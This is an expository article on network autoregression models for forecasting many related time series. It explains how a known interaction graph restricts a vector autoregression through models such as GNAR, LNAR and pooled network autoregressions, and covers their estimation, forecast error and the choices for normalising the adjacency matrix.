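# Network autoregression for multivariate forecasting: how a known interaction graph enters the model, and what is lost when the graph must be estimated

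## Vector autoregression, graphs and forecast error

Network autoregression is a family of statistical models for forecasting many related quantities at once. Each quantity is a node in a graph, and the model predicts its next value from its own past values and those of its neighbours. These models are restricted versions of the vector autoregression, a linear model for several time series that became a standard tool of economists in the 1980s.

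In *Time Series Modeling on Dynamic Networks*, Krampe (2018) forecast the GDP of 33 economies that together produce more than 90% of world GDP. The data were quarterly figures from 1980 to 2014, and the forecasts covered the eight quarters of 2015 and 2016. A slump in one country may well spread to the countries that sell to it, and Krampe used International Monetary Fund trade figures to weight these influences. The weight for the influence of economy i on economy j is the trade between the two (exports plus imports) divided by all of j's trade, so the weights differ by direction. Suppose a small economy does 60 of its 100 units of trade with a large neighbour, whose own total is 600. The weight is then 0.6 for the large economy's influence on the small one and 0.1 for the small economy's influence on the large one.

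### The vector autoregression

A time series is a sequence of measurements at equally spaced times. A multivariate time series is several such sequences measured at the same times, so each date t has a list of values Xₜ with one entry per series. The number of series is d (33 here). A lag is the number of time steps back, so with quarterly data the value at lag 2 is the one from two quarters earlier.

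A vector autoregression, or VAR, with p lags is the equation

Xₜ = c + Φ₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + ΦₚXₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

where c is a list of constants and each Φ is a d-by-d table of coefficients. The entry in row i and column j of Φ₁ is the effect of last quarter's value of series j on this quarter's value of series i. The last term, εₜ, is the innovation, the part of today's values that the past does not determine. Lütkepohl, in *Vector autoregressive models*, an encyclopedia article, gives the usual assumptions: innovations have mean zero, their variances and covariances stay the same over time, and those of one date have no correlation with those of another. Within a single date they may well be correlated, since an oil shock hits many countries in the same quarter.

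Take two economies, P and Q, and measure growth as the distance from its long-run average, in percentage points, so that the constants drop out. A VAR with one lag might then be:

- growth of P next quarter = 0.5 × P now + 0.2 × Q now + innovation
- growth of Q next quarter = 0.1 × P now + 0.6 × Q now + innovation

Influence runs both ways here, and at different strengths.

The series must also be stationary, which means roughly that their means, their variances and the correlations between values a given number of steps apart do not change over time. In a stationary VAR, the effect of any one innovation dies away as it passes repeatedly through the coefficients. GDP trends upward, and Krampe's tests suggested that even its logarithm is not stationary. Krampe therefore modelled the growth rate, the change in log GDP from one quarter to the next, and then added up the forecast growth rates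 to get back to GDP.

The trouble with the VAR is its size. Each lag adds d² coefficients, so 100 series need 10,000 coefficients per lag. OTexts' *12.3 Vector autoregressions* gives the total for p lags, including constants, as d + pd², or 1 + pd per equation. Five series with three lags need 80 coefficients. The forecaster also has to choose p, usually with a score that rewards fit and penalizes each coefficient, and these scores can disagree widely. In the OTexts example of US consumption and income, one criterion selects five lags (22 coefficients), while the stricter Bayesian information criterion (BIC) selects one (6 coefficients).

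The 140 quarters of data give 139 growth rates for each of the 33 economies. With one lag, each equation has 34 coefficients and 138 usable observations, which is tight but workable. With four lags, a natural choice for quarterly data, each equation has 133 coefficients and 135 observations. With five lags, there are more coefficients than observations, so ordinary least squares no longer has a unique solution.

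Such a model fits the past well and forecasts badly because least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared errors in the sample. An extra coefficient can never worsen that fit and nearly always improves it a little, even when the true coefficient is zero, because some of the innovations in a finite sample will happen to line up with any added variable. Those coincidences do not recur in the next quarter. By a rule of thumb from linear regression with m coefficients and n observations, the average squared error in the sample is about (1 − m/n) times the innovation variance, while the error on new data is at least about (1 + m/n) times that variance. For the one-lag model of the 33 economies, m/n is roughly 1/4, so the model's average squared error will be about 25% below that of the best possible forecast in the sample and at least about 25% above it on new data. With four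 lags, the fitted model would reproduce the history almost exactly, and its coefficients would be mostly noise.

Knight, Leeming and colleagues (2019), in *Generalised Network Autoregressive Processes and the GNAR package*, fitted several models to 51 years of annual growth figures for 35 countries and forecast the 52nd. A one-lag VAR for 35 series has 1,225 coefficients. Knight and colleagues set the statistically weak ones to zero, which left 199, and the squared forecast errors summed to 26.2 over the 35 countries. Separate autoregressions, in which each country depends only on its own past, had 38 coefficients in total, and their squared errors summed to 8.1. This is a single forecast year, and the VAR was at a disadvantage because about a fifth of the observations were missing and its software could not run until Knight and colleagues replaced them with zeros. Still, the VAR did worse,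 as the counting argument would lead us to expect. A VAR with enough lags contains the separate autoregressions as a special case, so with the true coefficients it could not do worse on average, and the extra error comes from having to estimate them.

Krampe nevertheless chose the VAR as the benchmark for the GDP forecasts because earlier work by Massimiliano Marcellino had found that a carefully specified VAR can hardly be beaten at that task. Careful specification largely means keeping the model small. OTexts advises using few series and mentions two ways to restrict a larger model. A sparse VAR sets many coefficients to zero, and shrinkage pulls them all towards smaller values. But the forecaster then has to work out which coefficients matter from the same record, which was already too short. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2017), who had social networks with very many users in mind, noted in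 *Network Vector Autoregression* that, to their knowledge, none of these methods used directly observable relationships. Information about who follows whom, or who trades with whom, comes from outside the series, so no coefficients have to be estimated to obtain it.

### Graphs, neighbours and the direction of an edge

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In network autoregression, each node represents one time series, and an edge means that one series may influence another. The influence can go both ways if the edge is undirected, but only one way if it is directed.

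Knight and colleagues supply a small example with their software, the GNAR package for the statistical language R. It has five nodes, A to E, and five undirected edges: A–D, A–E, B–C, B–D and C–D. B, C and D form a triangle, A hangs off D, and E hangs off A. The adjacency matrix holds the same information as a table, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
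|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **E** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because a node is not its own neighbour; a separate coefficient measures its dependence on its own past. The edges are undirected, so the table is symmetric about that diagonal and each edge appears twice. This is why the package's printed summary lists ten edges for this five-edge graph. Where edges differ in strength, weights such as trade shares replace the ones, and most network models use a rescaled version of the table.

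A node is a stage-r neighbour of another if the shortest path between them has exactly r edges. A stage-1 neighbour therefore shares an edge with the node, and a stage-2 neighbour is a neighbour's neighbour that is not already a neighbour. Each pair of nodes belongs to at most one stage. For example, B and C are stage-1 neighbours even though a longer path connects them through D.

| Node | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
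|---|---|---|---|
| A | D, E | B, C | none |
| B | C, D | A | E |
| C | B, D | A | E |
| D | A, B, C | E | none |
| E | A | D | B, C |

The literature has two opposite conventions for directed edges. Zhu and colleagues write aᵢⱼ = 1 when user i follows user j on a network such as Twitter. Users see the posts of the people they follow, so j influences i, and the influence runs against the arrow. By default, Krampe uses an edge from i to j to mean that i influences j. Krampe notes that swapping the rows and columns of the matrix turns one convention into the other. In the trade example, forgetting to swap them when the conventions differ would wrongly give the small economy a weight of 0.6 in the large one's equation.

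We use the convention of Zhu and colleagues, in which aᵢⱼ is nonzero when node j may influence node i. This matches the VAR, where the row of a coefficient table is the series that receives the influence and the column is the series that exerts it. Row i then shows which other nodes can enter the equation for node i. In the five-node graph, row E has a single 1, under A, so a model limited to stage-1 neighbours would predict E one step ahead using only the past values of A and E.

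### Horizon, squared error and the error floor

The horizon h is the number of steps ahead being forecast. To forecast one step ahead, the forecaster puts the latest observations into the VAR equation and sets the unknown innovation to its mean, zero. Forecasting two steps ahead requires next quarter's values, which are not yet known, so the forecaster uses the one-step forecasts in their place. Repeating this substitution to reach longer horizons is called recursive forecasting.

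Suppose P's growth is now 2 points above its average and Q's is 1 point above. The one-step forecast for P is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, and for Q it is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Putting these forecasts back into the model gives 0.76 for P and 0.60 for Q two quarters ahead. The forecasts drift towards zero, the long-run average, as they must in a stationary model.

Forecast accuracy is usually measured by the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Krampe averaged it over all nodes and 1,000 simulated histories. Squaring gives large errors much more weight. The forecast with the smallest MSE is the expected value of the future given everything observed so far, and the recursion gives exactly this value when the innovations are independent over time.

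Even this ideal forecast misses. One step ahead, its error is the innovation itself, which by definition nobody could have foreseen. At longer horizons earlier innovations pile up behind the latest one. For a VAR with one lag, a forecast made at date T has the h-step error

εₜ₊ₕ + Φεₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + Φʰ⁻¹εₜ₊₁, with t = T.

If the innovations of P and Q are independent with variance 1, the smallest possible MSE for P is 1 at one step. At two steps it is 1 + 0.5² + 0.2² = 1.29, because the previous quarter's surprises in both economies now affect P's growth. It rises to 1.41 at three steps and 1.47 at four, then levels off at about 1.53, the variance of P's growth. The chapter on forecasting VAR processes in *A Companion to Theoretical Econometrics* gives the general result that the smallest possible MSE never exceeds the series' own variance for stationary series, but generally grows without limit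 for series that behave like a random walk.

An MSE therefore means little unless one knows the lowest MSE achievable. Krampe ran one simulation with an innovation variance of 1 and another with a variance of 5. A one-step MSE of 5 would be five times the minimum in the first simulation and equal to the minimum in the second. With real data nobody knows the minimum, so forecasters can only compare models with each other.

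A forecaster can reduce only the error above the floor. When the model has the right form, the *Companion* chapter splits the forecast error into two independent parts. The first comes from future innovations. The second is the gap between the forecast with estimated coefficients and the forecast with the true ones, and it shrinks as the sample grows. In Krampe's simulation with four nodes and a floor of 1, a network model that had the right form and received the true network, including its future values, reached a one-step MSE of 1.24 with 50 observations, 1.07 with 100 and 1.01 with 200. If the form is wrong, for example because the model omits an edge that matters, there is a further error that more data will not remove.

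A graph can reduce only the part of the forecast error above the floor. It rules out most of the d² coefficients in advance, which should cut the estimation error but risks excluding some that belong in the model. The first question is how much accuracy this adds and whether the gain lasts as the forecast horizon grows. Forecasters may also not have the graph. Trade changes from year to year, so using Krampe's model at the end of 2014 to forecast growth in 2016 requires trade figures for 2015, which do not exist yet. In other cases the links exist but nobody has recorded them, or the recorded links are only a rough substitute for the ones that carry the influence. The second question is how much the squared error increases when an estimate replaces the true graph.

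## How the graph restricts the coefficients of the model

A network autoregression reduces the number of coefficients to estimate, which is d² per lag in a VAR, in two ways. It sets the coefficient for a pair of nodes to zero if the graph does not link them, and it ties the remaining coefficients together so that a few parameters determine them all. Nason, Salnikov and Cortina-Borja (2025), in *New tools for network time series with an application to COVID-19 hospitalisations*, call these two steps selection and shrinkage. All network autoregressions use selection, but they differ greatly in how tightly they tie the remaining coefficients together.

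### A separate coefficient for each edge

Krampe's main model takes only the first step. With p lags it is

Xₜ = (A₁ ⊙ G₁(Adₜ₋₁)) Xₜ₋₁ + … + (Aₚ ⊙ Gₚ(Adₜ₋ₚ)) Xₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

where Adₜ is the adjacency matrix at date t, each A is a d-by-d table of unknown coefficients, and each G is a function that the forecaster chooses in advance. The symbol ⊙ stands for element-by-element multiplication: the entry in row i and column j of one table multiplies the entry in the same place in the other. A zero in the graph therefore removes the coefficient in that place, and a weight scales it. If the coefficient is 0.5 and the trade share is 0.6, the effect is 0.3. If the trade share later falls to 0.4, the effect falls to 0.2, although the coefficient has not changed.

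The function G turns the recorded network into a table of permitted influences. In the simplest case it returns the adjacency matrix, with rows and columns swapped if the edges point the other way. To let each node depend on its own past, the forecaster puts ones on the diagonal. To let neighbours' neighbours also have a direct influence, Krampe suggests replacing every positive entry of Ad + Ad² with a one, because the square of an adjacency matrix of zeros and ones counts the two-edge paths between each pair of nodes. In the five-node graph, the equation for E would then contain A, D and also E itself, because a two-edge path leads from E to A and back.

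If each node depends only on its own past and the pasts of its direct neighbours, this graph leaves 15 of the VAR's 25 coefficients per lag. The saving is much larger in a big, sparse graph, where 100 nodes with five neighbours each need 600 coefficients per lag instead of 10,000. A dense graph may save nothing. If each of 33 economies trades with all the others, no trade weight is zero, and the edge-wise model has as many coefficients as the VAR. Krampe therefore warns that the model needs many more dates than nodes unless the network is very sparse.

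### One coefficient for all neighbours

For larger networks, Krampe proposes a second model, LNAR, which has two coefficients per node at each lag. One multiplies the node's own past value and the other multiplies a weighted sum of its neighbours' past values. With p lags and a constant, each node has 2p + 1 coefficients, however many nodes there are. For the 33 economies, an equation with one lag has 3 coefficients instead of the VAR's 34, and an equation with four lags has 9 instead of 133. Krampe also derives a bound on each equation's estimation error, and this bound does not depend on the number of nodes.

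The drawback is that the graph now fixes the relative importance of the neighbours. If one trading partner has three times the weight of another, its growth must have three times the effect in the model. The data can only determine how much the partners matter as a group.

Zhu and colleagues go further and give every node the same coefficients. Their model for the users of a social network is

Yᵢₜ = β₀ + Zᵢ′γ + β₁ × (average of last period's Y over the users whom i follows) + β₂ Yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + εᵢₜ

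where Zᵢ contains fixed traits of user i, such as gender, and γ contains their coefficients. β₁ is the network effect and β₂ is the own-lag effect, which Zhu and colleagues call the momentum effect. For all users together, the model is

Yₜ = B₀ + G Yₜ₋₁ + Eₜ, with G = β₁W + β₂I.

W is the adjacency matrix with each row divided by its sum, I is the identity matrix, and B₀ collects the constants and traits. G is the coefficient matrix of a one-lag VAR and is unrelated to Krampe's function G. If user i follows four people, row i of G has β₁/4 in each of their columns, β₂ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph and the two unknown numbers β₁ and β₂ therefore determine every entry of G.

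The generalised network autoregressive (GNAR) model, which Knight and colleagues fit with their software, relaxes this by allowing a different own-lag coefficient for each node and a separate network coefficient for each stage of neighbours. All nodes share the network coefficients. Without its constant and traits, the model of Zhu and colleagues is the special case with only stage-1 neighbours and one own-lag coefficient shared by all nodes. The order of a GNAR model gives the number of lags, followed in brackets by the number of neighbour stages at each lag. For example, GNAR(2,[1,1]) has two lags and includes direct neighbours at both.

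Knight and colleagues fitted this model to simulated data on the five-node graph, with a shared own-lag coefficient. It has four coefficients, where a two-lag VAR has 50. A's neighbours are D and E, so the forecast for A is

The forecast of A's next value is 0.206 × A's last value + 0.503 × the average of D and E at that date + 0.021 × A's value one step earlier − 0.095 × the average of D and E at that earlier date.

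Suppose A's latest value was 1, and those of D and E were 3 and 1, which average 2. One step earlier, A's value was 2, and D and E averaged 1. The forecast for A is 0.206 + 1.006 + 0.042 − 0.095, or about 1.16.

The equations for the other nodes use the same four numbers, but a neighbour's coefficient depends on how many neighbours the node has. A's last value has a coefficient of 0.503 in the equation for E, which has no other neighbour. In the equation for D, which has three neighbours, its coefficient is a third of that, about 0.168. A VAR would have to estimate these two coefficients separately.

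The following table gives the number of coefficients per lag, without constants, when only direct neighbours count.

| Model | Five-node graph | 100 nodes with five neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| VAR | 25 | 10,000 |
| Edge-wise model (Krampe) | 15 | 600 |
| LNAR (Krampe) | 10 | 200 |
| GNAR with node-specific own-lag coefficients | 6 | 101 |
| GNAR with a shared own-lag coefficient, or the model of Zhu and colleagues | 2 | 2 |

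Each further stage of neighbours adds only one coefficient per lag to a GNAR model for the whole network. For wind speeds at 102 weather stations in England and Wales, Knight and colleagues chose a model with two lags, using five stages of neighbours at the first lag and one at the second. This model has eight coefficients, whereas a two-lag VAR for the same stations has 20,808. At the first lag, the coefficient for direct neighbours was 0.109, and those for the four more distant stages were between 0.023 and 0.047.

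### What the names mean

The abbreviations often cause confusion. Krampe uses "NAR" for the edge-wise model, while Zhu and colleagues use it for their model with one network effect, so a warning that NAR needs long series is true only of the edge-wise model. Krampe spells out LNAR as "Large Network AutoRegression", and the model is meant for large numbers of nodes. The L does not stand for "linear", which would not distinguish the model anyway, because all four models are linear in the past values once the network is given.

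The meanings of the Greek letters also vary between models. In GNAR and LNAR, α is the own-lag coefficient and β the network coefficient, but Zhu and colleagues reverse these roles in the version of their model with several lags.

### Estimation by least squares

All four models can be fitted by ordinary least squares. For the pooled model with one lag, and leaving out the constant, the procedure is as follows. Each node at each date supplies one row with three numbers: its current value y, its own previous value u, and the average z of its neighbours' previous values. N nodes observed over T steps supply NT rows. For any trial values of β₁ and β₂, the error in a row is y − β₁z − β₂u. Least squares chooses the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors. Setting the derivatives of that sum to zero gives two equations in two unknowns:

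β₁Σz² + β₂Σzu = Σzy

β₁Σzu + β₂Σu² = Σuy

The sums run over all nodes and dates. Extra lags and stages add columns to the table and equations to the system, but the method stays the same. The graph is used only to calculate z.

Krampe fits a separate regression for each node, with one row for each of that node's dates. The edge-wise model has one column for each neighbour, and LNAR has one column for the neighbours' weighted sum. GNAR with node-specific own-lag coefficients fits all the nodes in a single regression because they share the network coefficients, but each own-lag column is zero except in the rows of its own node.

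Knight and colleagues fitted this last version to 200 simulated dates for the five-node graph. The true own-lag coefficients were 0.4, 0, −0.6, 0 and 0, and the estimates were 0.46, 0.13, −0.49, 0.04 and 0.02. The shared network coefficient was 0.3, and its estimate was 0.25. So even in a small model with the correct graph, coefficient estimates can be off by more than 0.1 after 200 dates.

Pooling helps because it adds rows without adding unknowns. Suppose β₁ is the only coefficient. Its estimate is Σzy/Σz², which equals β₁ + Σzε/Σz². If the innovations are independent with variance σ², the variance of the estimate is roughly σ²/Σz². If each of the NT rows adds about v to Σz², the standard error is about σ/√(NTv). A regression for a single node has only T rows, so its standard error is about σ/√(Tv). Pooling 100 nodes therefore cuts the standard error by a factor of ten.

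Zhu and colleagues prove that the full model has this precision, of order √(NT), as the numbers of nodes and dates both grow. They also prove that the estimates converge at the rate √N when the number of dates stays fixed, so a large network can make up for a short record. In their simulations with 30 dates, the typical error in the network effect fell from 0.045 with 100 nodes to 0.013 with 1,000. Two samples with the same number of rows gave similar errors, 0.025 with 100 nodes and 100 dates and 0.022 with 1,000 nodes and 10 dates.

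The rate depends on each new node adding information, which does not always happen. Zhu and colleagues also simulated networks in which a few users had very many followers. In the most extreme of these, the error in the estimated network effect fell only from 0.087 to 0.078 as the network grew from 100 to 1,000 nodes. This is probably because the average user followed about 35 others in the small network and 269 in the large one. An average over 269 people differs little from one user to the next, so the extra rows add almost no variation for estimating β₁.

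Common shocks cause a similar problem. Chen, Fan and Zhu (2020), in *Community Network Auto-Regression for High-Dimensional Time Series*, consider innovations that contain factors affecting most nodes at once. The N errors at one date are then no longer independent, and the convergence rate of ordinary least squares drops from √(NT) to √T. To restore the √(NT) rate, they fit the model once, estimate the common factors from the residuals, and fit it again with weights that allow for those factors. In their simulations with 400 dates, increasing the number of nodes from 200 to 800 left the error of the first fit unchanged but reduced that of the second.

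### Four weeks on Weibo

Zhu and colleagues applied their model to 2,982 users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, over four weeks. The outcome was the logarithm of one plus the number of characters a user posted in a week. A VAR would have needed almost 8.9 million coefficients, but the pooled model needed only five: a constant, the network effect, the own-lag effect and the effects of two traits.

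The estimated network effect was 0.09 and the own-lag effect was 0.78, so a user's own past output was a far better predictor than the output of the people they followed. If the people a user followed wrote about 2.7 times as much in one week, which is one unit on the logarithmic scale, the forecast for that user's output in the next week would rise by about 9%. The median user followed 48 accounts, so each of those accounts had a coefficient of only about 0.002.

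The standard errors were small, 0.018 for the network effect and 0.007 for the own-lag effect, but they assume that the users' innovations are independent. The four weeks of data contain only three week-to-week steps, and a public holiday that made everyone post less would be one shared shock rather than 2,982 independent ones. Chen and colleagues found that extra nodes add little precision when shocks are shared. The coefficients may also reflect lasting differences between people. The model accounts for these only through gender and the number of profile labels, so part of the own-lag coefficient of 0.78 may arise because some users always write a lot, and part of the network coefficient of 0.09 because talkative people follow each other.

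Zhu and colleagues also fitted the model to the first three weeks and forecast the fourth. The mean absolute error was 0.78 (coincidentally the same as the own-lag effect), against 3.34 for separate autoregressions for each user. The graph can account for little of this gap. Three weeks give each user only two pairs of consecutive values, and a line with a constant and a slope passes exactly through any two points, so the separate models fitted the noise as well. A pooled model with β₁ set to zero would be a better benchmark.

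Pooling coefficients can improve forecasts even without a graph. Knight and colleagues fitted a model with two lags and no neighbour terms to 50 years of annual growth data for 35 countries, then forecast the 51st year. The squared errors summed to 19.0 when each country had its own two lag coefficients, 70 in all, and to 11.5 when all the countries shared the same two. This comparison covers only one year, but the models with neighbour terms also generally forecast that year better when the countries shared own-lag coefficients. When a pooled network model beats separate autoregressions, some of the gain is therefore likely to come from sharing coefficients rather than from knowing the graph.

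### When neighbours differ

Pooling assumes that all neighbours' effects have the same sign and, apart from the known weights, the same size. Zhu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their model. For example, a rise in the oil price that helps an exporter's growth may hurt its customers, and a competitor's success can reduce a firm's sales.

Suppose a node has two neighbours whose values are independent, and that these values and the innovation all have variance 1. If the true coefficients are 0.4 and −0.4, the best coefficient on the neighbours' average is zero. The pooled model then leaves out the neighbours' combined effect, which has variance 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so its one-step squared error stays 32% above the minimum however long the record is. LNAR has the same problem because its coefficient varies between nodes but not between the neighbours of one node.

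Differences in strength do much less harm than differences in sign. If the true coefficients are 0.4 and 0.2, the pooled model uses about 0.3 for both, and the loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, or 2%. Estimating a second coefficient would avoid this loss but add about 1/T to the squared error, so separate coefficients help only with more than about 50 dates, whereas with opposite signs they help after a handful. For independent neighbours like these, separate coefficients generally help once the standard deviation of the true coefficients across neighbours exceeds about 1/√T, which is roughly the standard error of each estimate. With 100 dates the threshold is 0.1. A network effect of 0.3 spread over ten neighbours averages only 0.03 each, so pooling will usually forecast better unless some neighbours are much stronger than others or have the opposite sign.

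How often real networks contain such differences is an empirical question. Nason and colleagues note that GNAR models have proved useful for many series that behave similarly across nodes, but they do not regard the models as limited to such cases. They also cite Yin and others (2023), who give each node its own network coefficient and test whether the coefficients are equal.

When the forecaster knows which edges are different, the simplest remedy is to give each type of edge its own coefficients, which GNAR allows. Knight and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in which some edges represent infection carried by the wind and others direct infection. A model with C types of edge has C times as many network coefficients as a model with one type, which is still far fewer than one for every edge, but someone has to classify the edges beforehand.

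Chen and colleagues instead look for the differences in the graph itself. They assume that the nodes fall into K communities and estimate a K-by-K table, whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of community j on community i. The entries can be negative, and the effect of one community on another need not equal the reverse effect. With three communities there are nine network coefficients. The model uses individual edges only to identify the communities, so a node can respond to members of a community with whom it has no edge. This is a large departure from the pooled model, in which the edges determine which nodes influence each other.

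When Chen and colleagues simulated two communities with network effects of opposite sign, the community model gave far more accurate estimates and predictions than the model with one network effect. When they generated the data from the simpler model, that model gave the more accurate estimates with 50 dates, but the community model was nearly as accurate. They also modeled the daily returns of 2,187 Chinese stocks in 2014, linking two stocks if they shared one of their ten largest shareholders. With three communities, they reported a 20–30% gain in prediction accuracy over the model of Zhu and colleagues. The community model also allows for common factors, which matter a great deal in a stock market, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the different network effects.

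Another approach is to start with a model that has many coefficients and let the data influence how far they shrink. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Bayesian Generalized Network Autoregressive Model with Structured Shrinkage and Persistence Priors*, give each coefficient a prior, a probability distribution that describes its plausible values before the data are observed. Each node's own-lag coefficient is the sum of a part common to all nodes and a deviation specific to that node, and the prior pulls both towards zero. If a node's data are uninformative, its coefficient therefore ends up close to those of the other nodes. For the network coefficients, the prior variance at lag j and stage r is proportional to j⁻ᵃ r⁻ᵈ, where the data help to choose a and d. If both are 1, a coefficient at lag 3 and stage 2 has a sixth of the prior variance of one at lag 1 and stage 1, so stronger evidence is needed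 to move its estimate away from zero.

Kim and Kim tested this on simulated networks of 20 nodes, with three kinds of random graph and between 20 and 160 dates. They always gave their model five lags and three stages, more than the true process had. Ordinary GNAR chose its order with the BIC. The third competitor was a Bayesian VAR, which shrinks its coefficients but does not use the graph. On the graphs with edges placed independently at random, the root mean squared errors over five steps were:

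| Dates | Bayesian GNAR | GNAR | Bayesian VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.392 | 0.395 | 0.634 |
| 40 | 0.380 | 0.378 | 0.499 |
| 80 | 0.370 | 0.369 | 0.423 |
| 160 | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.388 |

The restrictions from the graph helped a great deal with 20 dates but rather little with 160. The Bayesian VAR again fitted the sample very well but forecast poorly. With 20 dates, its typical error within the sample was 0.08, although the innovations had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so it had mostly fitted noise. The prior made almost no difference to the accuracy of GNAR. Its main benefits are that the forecaster need not search for the right order and that the forecasts come with reliable ranges, since the 95% intervals contained the outcome about 94% of the time. On the wind speeds at 50 of the British stations, the errors were 0.477 for Bayesian GNAR, 0.490 for GNAR and 0.541 for the Bayesian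 VAR.

These results give little evidence about how pooling performs when neighbours have unequal effects. Kim and Kim generated all the simulated data from a GNAR process with shared coefficients and gave both GNAR models the true graph, so pooling was correct by design. Their model lets nodes differ in how they respond to their own past, but it keeps a single network coefficient for each lag and stage, so two neighbours with opposite effects would still cancel out. Kim and Kim do not learn the network weights from the data, which they leave to future research.

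In *Nonlinear Network Autoregression*, Armillotta and Fokianos (2023) allow the response to the neighbours to be nonlinear. In one of their models, the network effect is β₁ + α when the neighbours' average is near zero and moves smoothly to β₁ as the average grows in either direction. In another, all the coefficients jump when the average crosses a threshold, as they might when an epidemic turns from growth to decline. A third lets the intercept vary with the neighbours' activity. Each contains the linear model of Zhu and colleagues as a special case, and Armillotta and Fokianos provide tests of whether that model is adequate, for both counts and continuous values. They mention social media "superstars" with outsized influence as a reason to look beyond linear models, but all three models use the unweighted average of the neighbours, which gives a superstar the same weight as any other neighbour.

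## Normalising the adjacency matrix

The pooled models average over a node's neighbours by dividing each row of the adjacency matrix by its sum. Other ways to scale the matrix imply different assumptions about how influence spreads. The choice matters only when some nodes have more neighbours than others, because in an undirected graph where every node has k neighbours, all the normalisations below divide every entry by k and give the same forecasts.

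In the five-node graph, D has three neighbours, E has one, and A, B and C have two each. D and E therefore show the differences best.

### Five versions of the same graph

Without normalisation, D responds to the sum of the values of its neighbours A, B and C, and a fourth neighbour would add to that sum. This may suit an epidemic, where three infected neighbours mean roughly three times the exposure of one.

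Row normalisation divides each entry by the sum of its row. D's three neighbours then each have a weight of 1/3, and D responds to their average. A fourth neighbour would reduce each weight to 1/4 and leave the total influence on D unchanged. This is plausible when attention is limited, since someone who follows 300 accounts probably does not react six times as strongly as someone who follows 50. Row normalisation has long been used in spatial statistics, and *Network Autocorrelation Models with Egocentric Data* (2020) cites its use by Ord in 1975 and Anselin in 1988.

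Column normalisation divides each entry by the sum of its column. Each column contains the influence of one source, so every source has a total influence of 1, divided among its targets. Half of A's influence goes to D and half to E. D also receives half of B's and half of C's, for a total of 1.5, while E receives only the half from A.

Symmetric normalisation divides each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is its number of neighbours or, in a weighted graph, the sum of its edge weights. *Inferring Latent Graphs from Stationary Signals Using a Graphical Autoregressive Model* (2024) gives this definition. The edge between A and D has weight 1/√(2 × 3), or about 0.408, in both directions. This is the geometric mean of the row-normalised weight (1/3) and the column-normalised weight (1/2). An edge therefore counts for less if the node at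 either end has many other neighbours.

The last method divides the whole matrix by its largest eigenvalue. Suppose we repeatedly replace each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. In the five-node graph, the ratios between the values soon settle, and every value then grows by the same factor at each step. That factor is the largest eigenvalue, here about 2.214, so every edge has a weight of 1/2.214, or 0.452. The influences of a node's neighbours are still added together, but each is multiplied by this smaller weight.

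| Normalisation | Weight of each neighbour in D's equation | Total weight in D's equation | Total weight in E's equation | Total weight of D in other equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Row | 0.333 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Column | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Symmetric | 0.408 | 1.225 | 0.707 | 1.225 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.452 | 1.355 | 0.452 | 1.355 |

The first and last rows of the table describe the same model. A network coefficient of 0.3 on the raw matrix has the same effect as one of 0.664 on the matrix divided by 2.214, and the least squares estimate adjusts to the scale of the matrix. Kelejian and Prucha (2010), in *Specification and estimation of spatial autoregressive models with autoregressive and heteroskedastic disturbances*, use the same algebra to make this point about spatial models in which all locations influence each other at the same date. Row normalisation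 uses a different divisor for each row, so no change in the coefficient can undo it. Kelejian and Prucha warn that it will generally lead to a misspecified model unless there are theoretical reasons for it. But their warning takes the raw weights as correct, and using raw weights also requires an assumption, that influence adds up across neighbours.

The choice of normalisation also affects the nodes' long-run means. Zhu and colleagues show that when all nodes have the same constant β₀, row normalisation gives them all the same mean, β₀/(1 − β₁ − β₂), regardless of the graph. With a constant of 1 and both coefficients equal to 0.2, this mean is 1.67. With the raw matrix and the same values, the mean is 3.26 for D but 1.88 for E. If well-connected nodes have higher levels, a row-normalised model can capture this only through the constants or the nodes' traits.

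### Isolated nodes, self-loops, edge weights and direction

A node without neighbours has a row sum of zero, so its row cannot be divided by its sum. *Improved Forecasting for Multivariate Time Series using GNAR models* (Liu, Nason and colleagues, 2026) sets all the weights in such a row to zero, so the node depends only on its own past. The same rule applies when a node has no neighbours at a particular stage. In the five-node graph, D has no stage-3 neighbours, so a stage-3 term adds nothing to its equation.

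Missing observations can temporarily isolate a node. If A has no data, E loses its only neighbour. D still has B and C, and Knight and colleagues raise the weights of these two nodes in D's equation from 1/3 to 1/2. This substitutes the average of the observed neighbours for the average of all three, which is reasonable if A behaves like B and C.

A self-loop is an edge from a node to itself, which appears as a nonzero entry on the diagonal of the adjacency matrix. Zhu and colleagues exclude self-loops by convention; a Twitter user, for example, cannot follow their own account. Adding self-loops before row normalisation would give D a weight of 1/4 on itself and E a weight of 1/2. The total effect of a node's own past would then be β₂ + β₁/4 for D but β₂ + β₁/2 for E, an unintended difference. Software may not remove self-loops automatically. In an example by Knight and colleagues, the GNAR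 package keeps two of them when it converts a random matrix into a network.

When edges have weights, the same formulas apply with the weights in place of the ones. If D's edges to A, B and C had weights of 1, 2 and 5, row normalisation would give 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8. Multiplying all three weights by ten would not change these values, so the row-normalised model uses only the relative strength of a node's edges. If the edges have distances, Knight and colleagues use the reciprocals of the distances as weights. For a stage-r neighbour, they define the distance as the smallest total along any path with r edges.

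In a directed graph, the row and column sums differ. For a Twitter user, the row sum is the number of accounts the user follows, which Armillotta and Fokianos call the out-degree, and the column sum is the number of followers. If a celebrity has a million followers, row normalisation gives the celebrity a weight of 1/50 in the equation of a follower who follows 50 accounts, while column normalisation gives a weight of one millionth.

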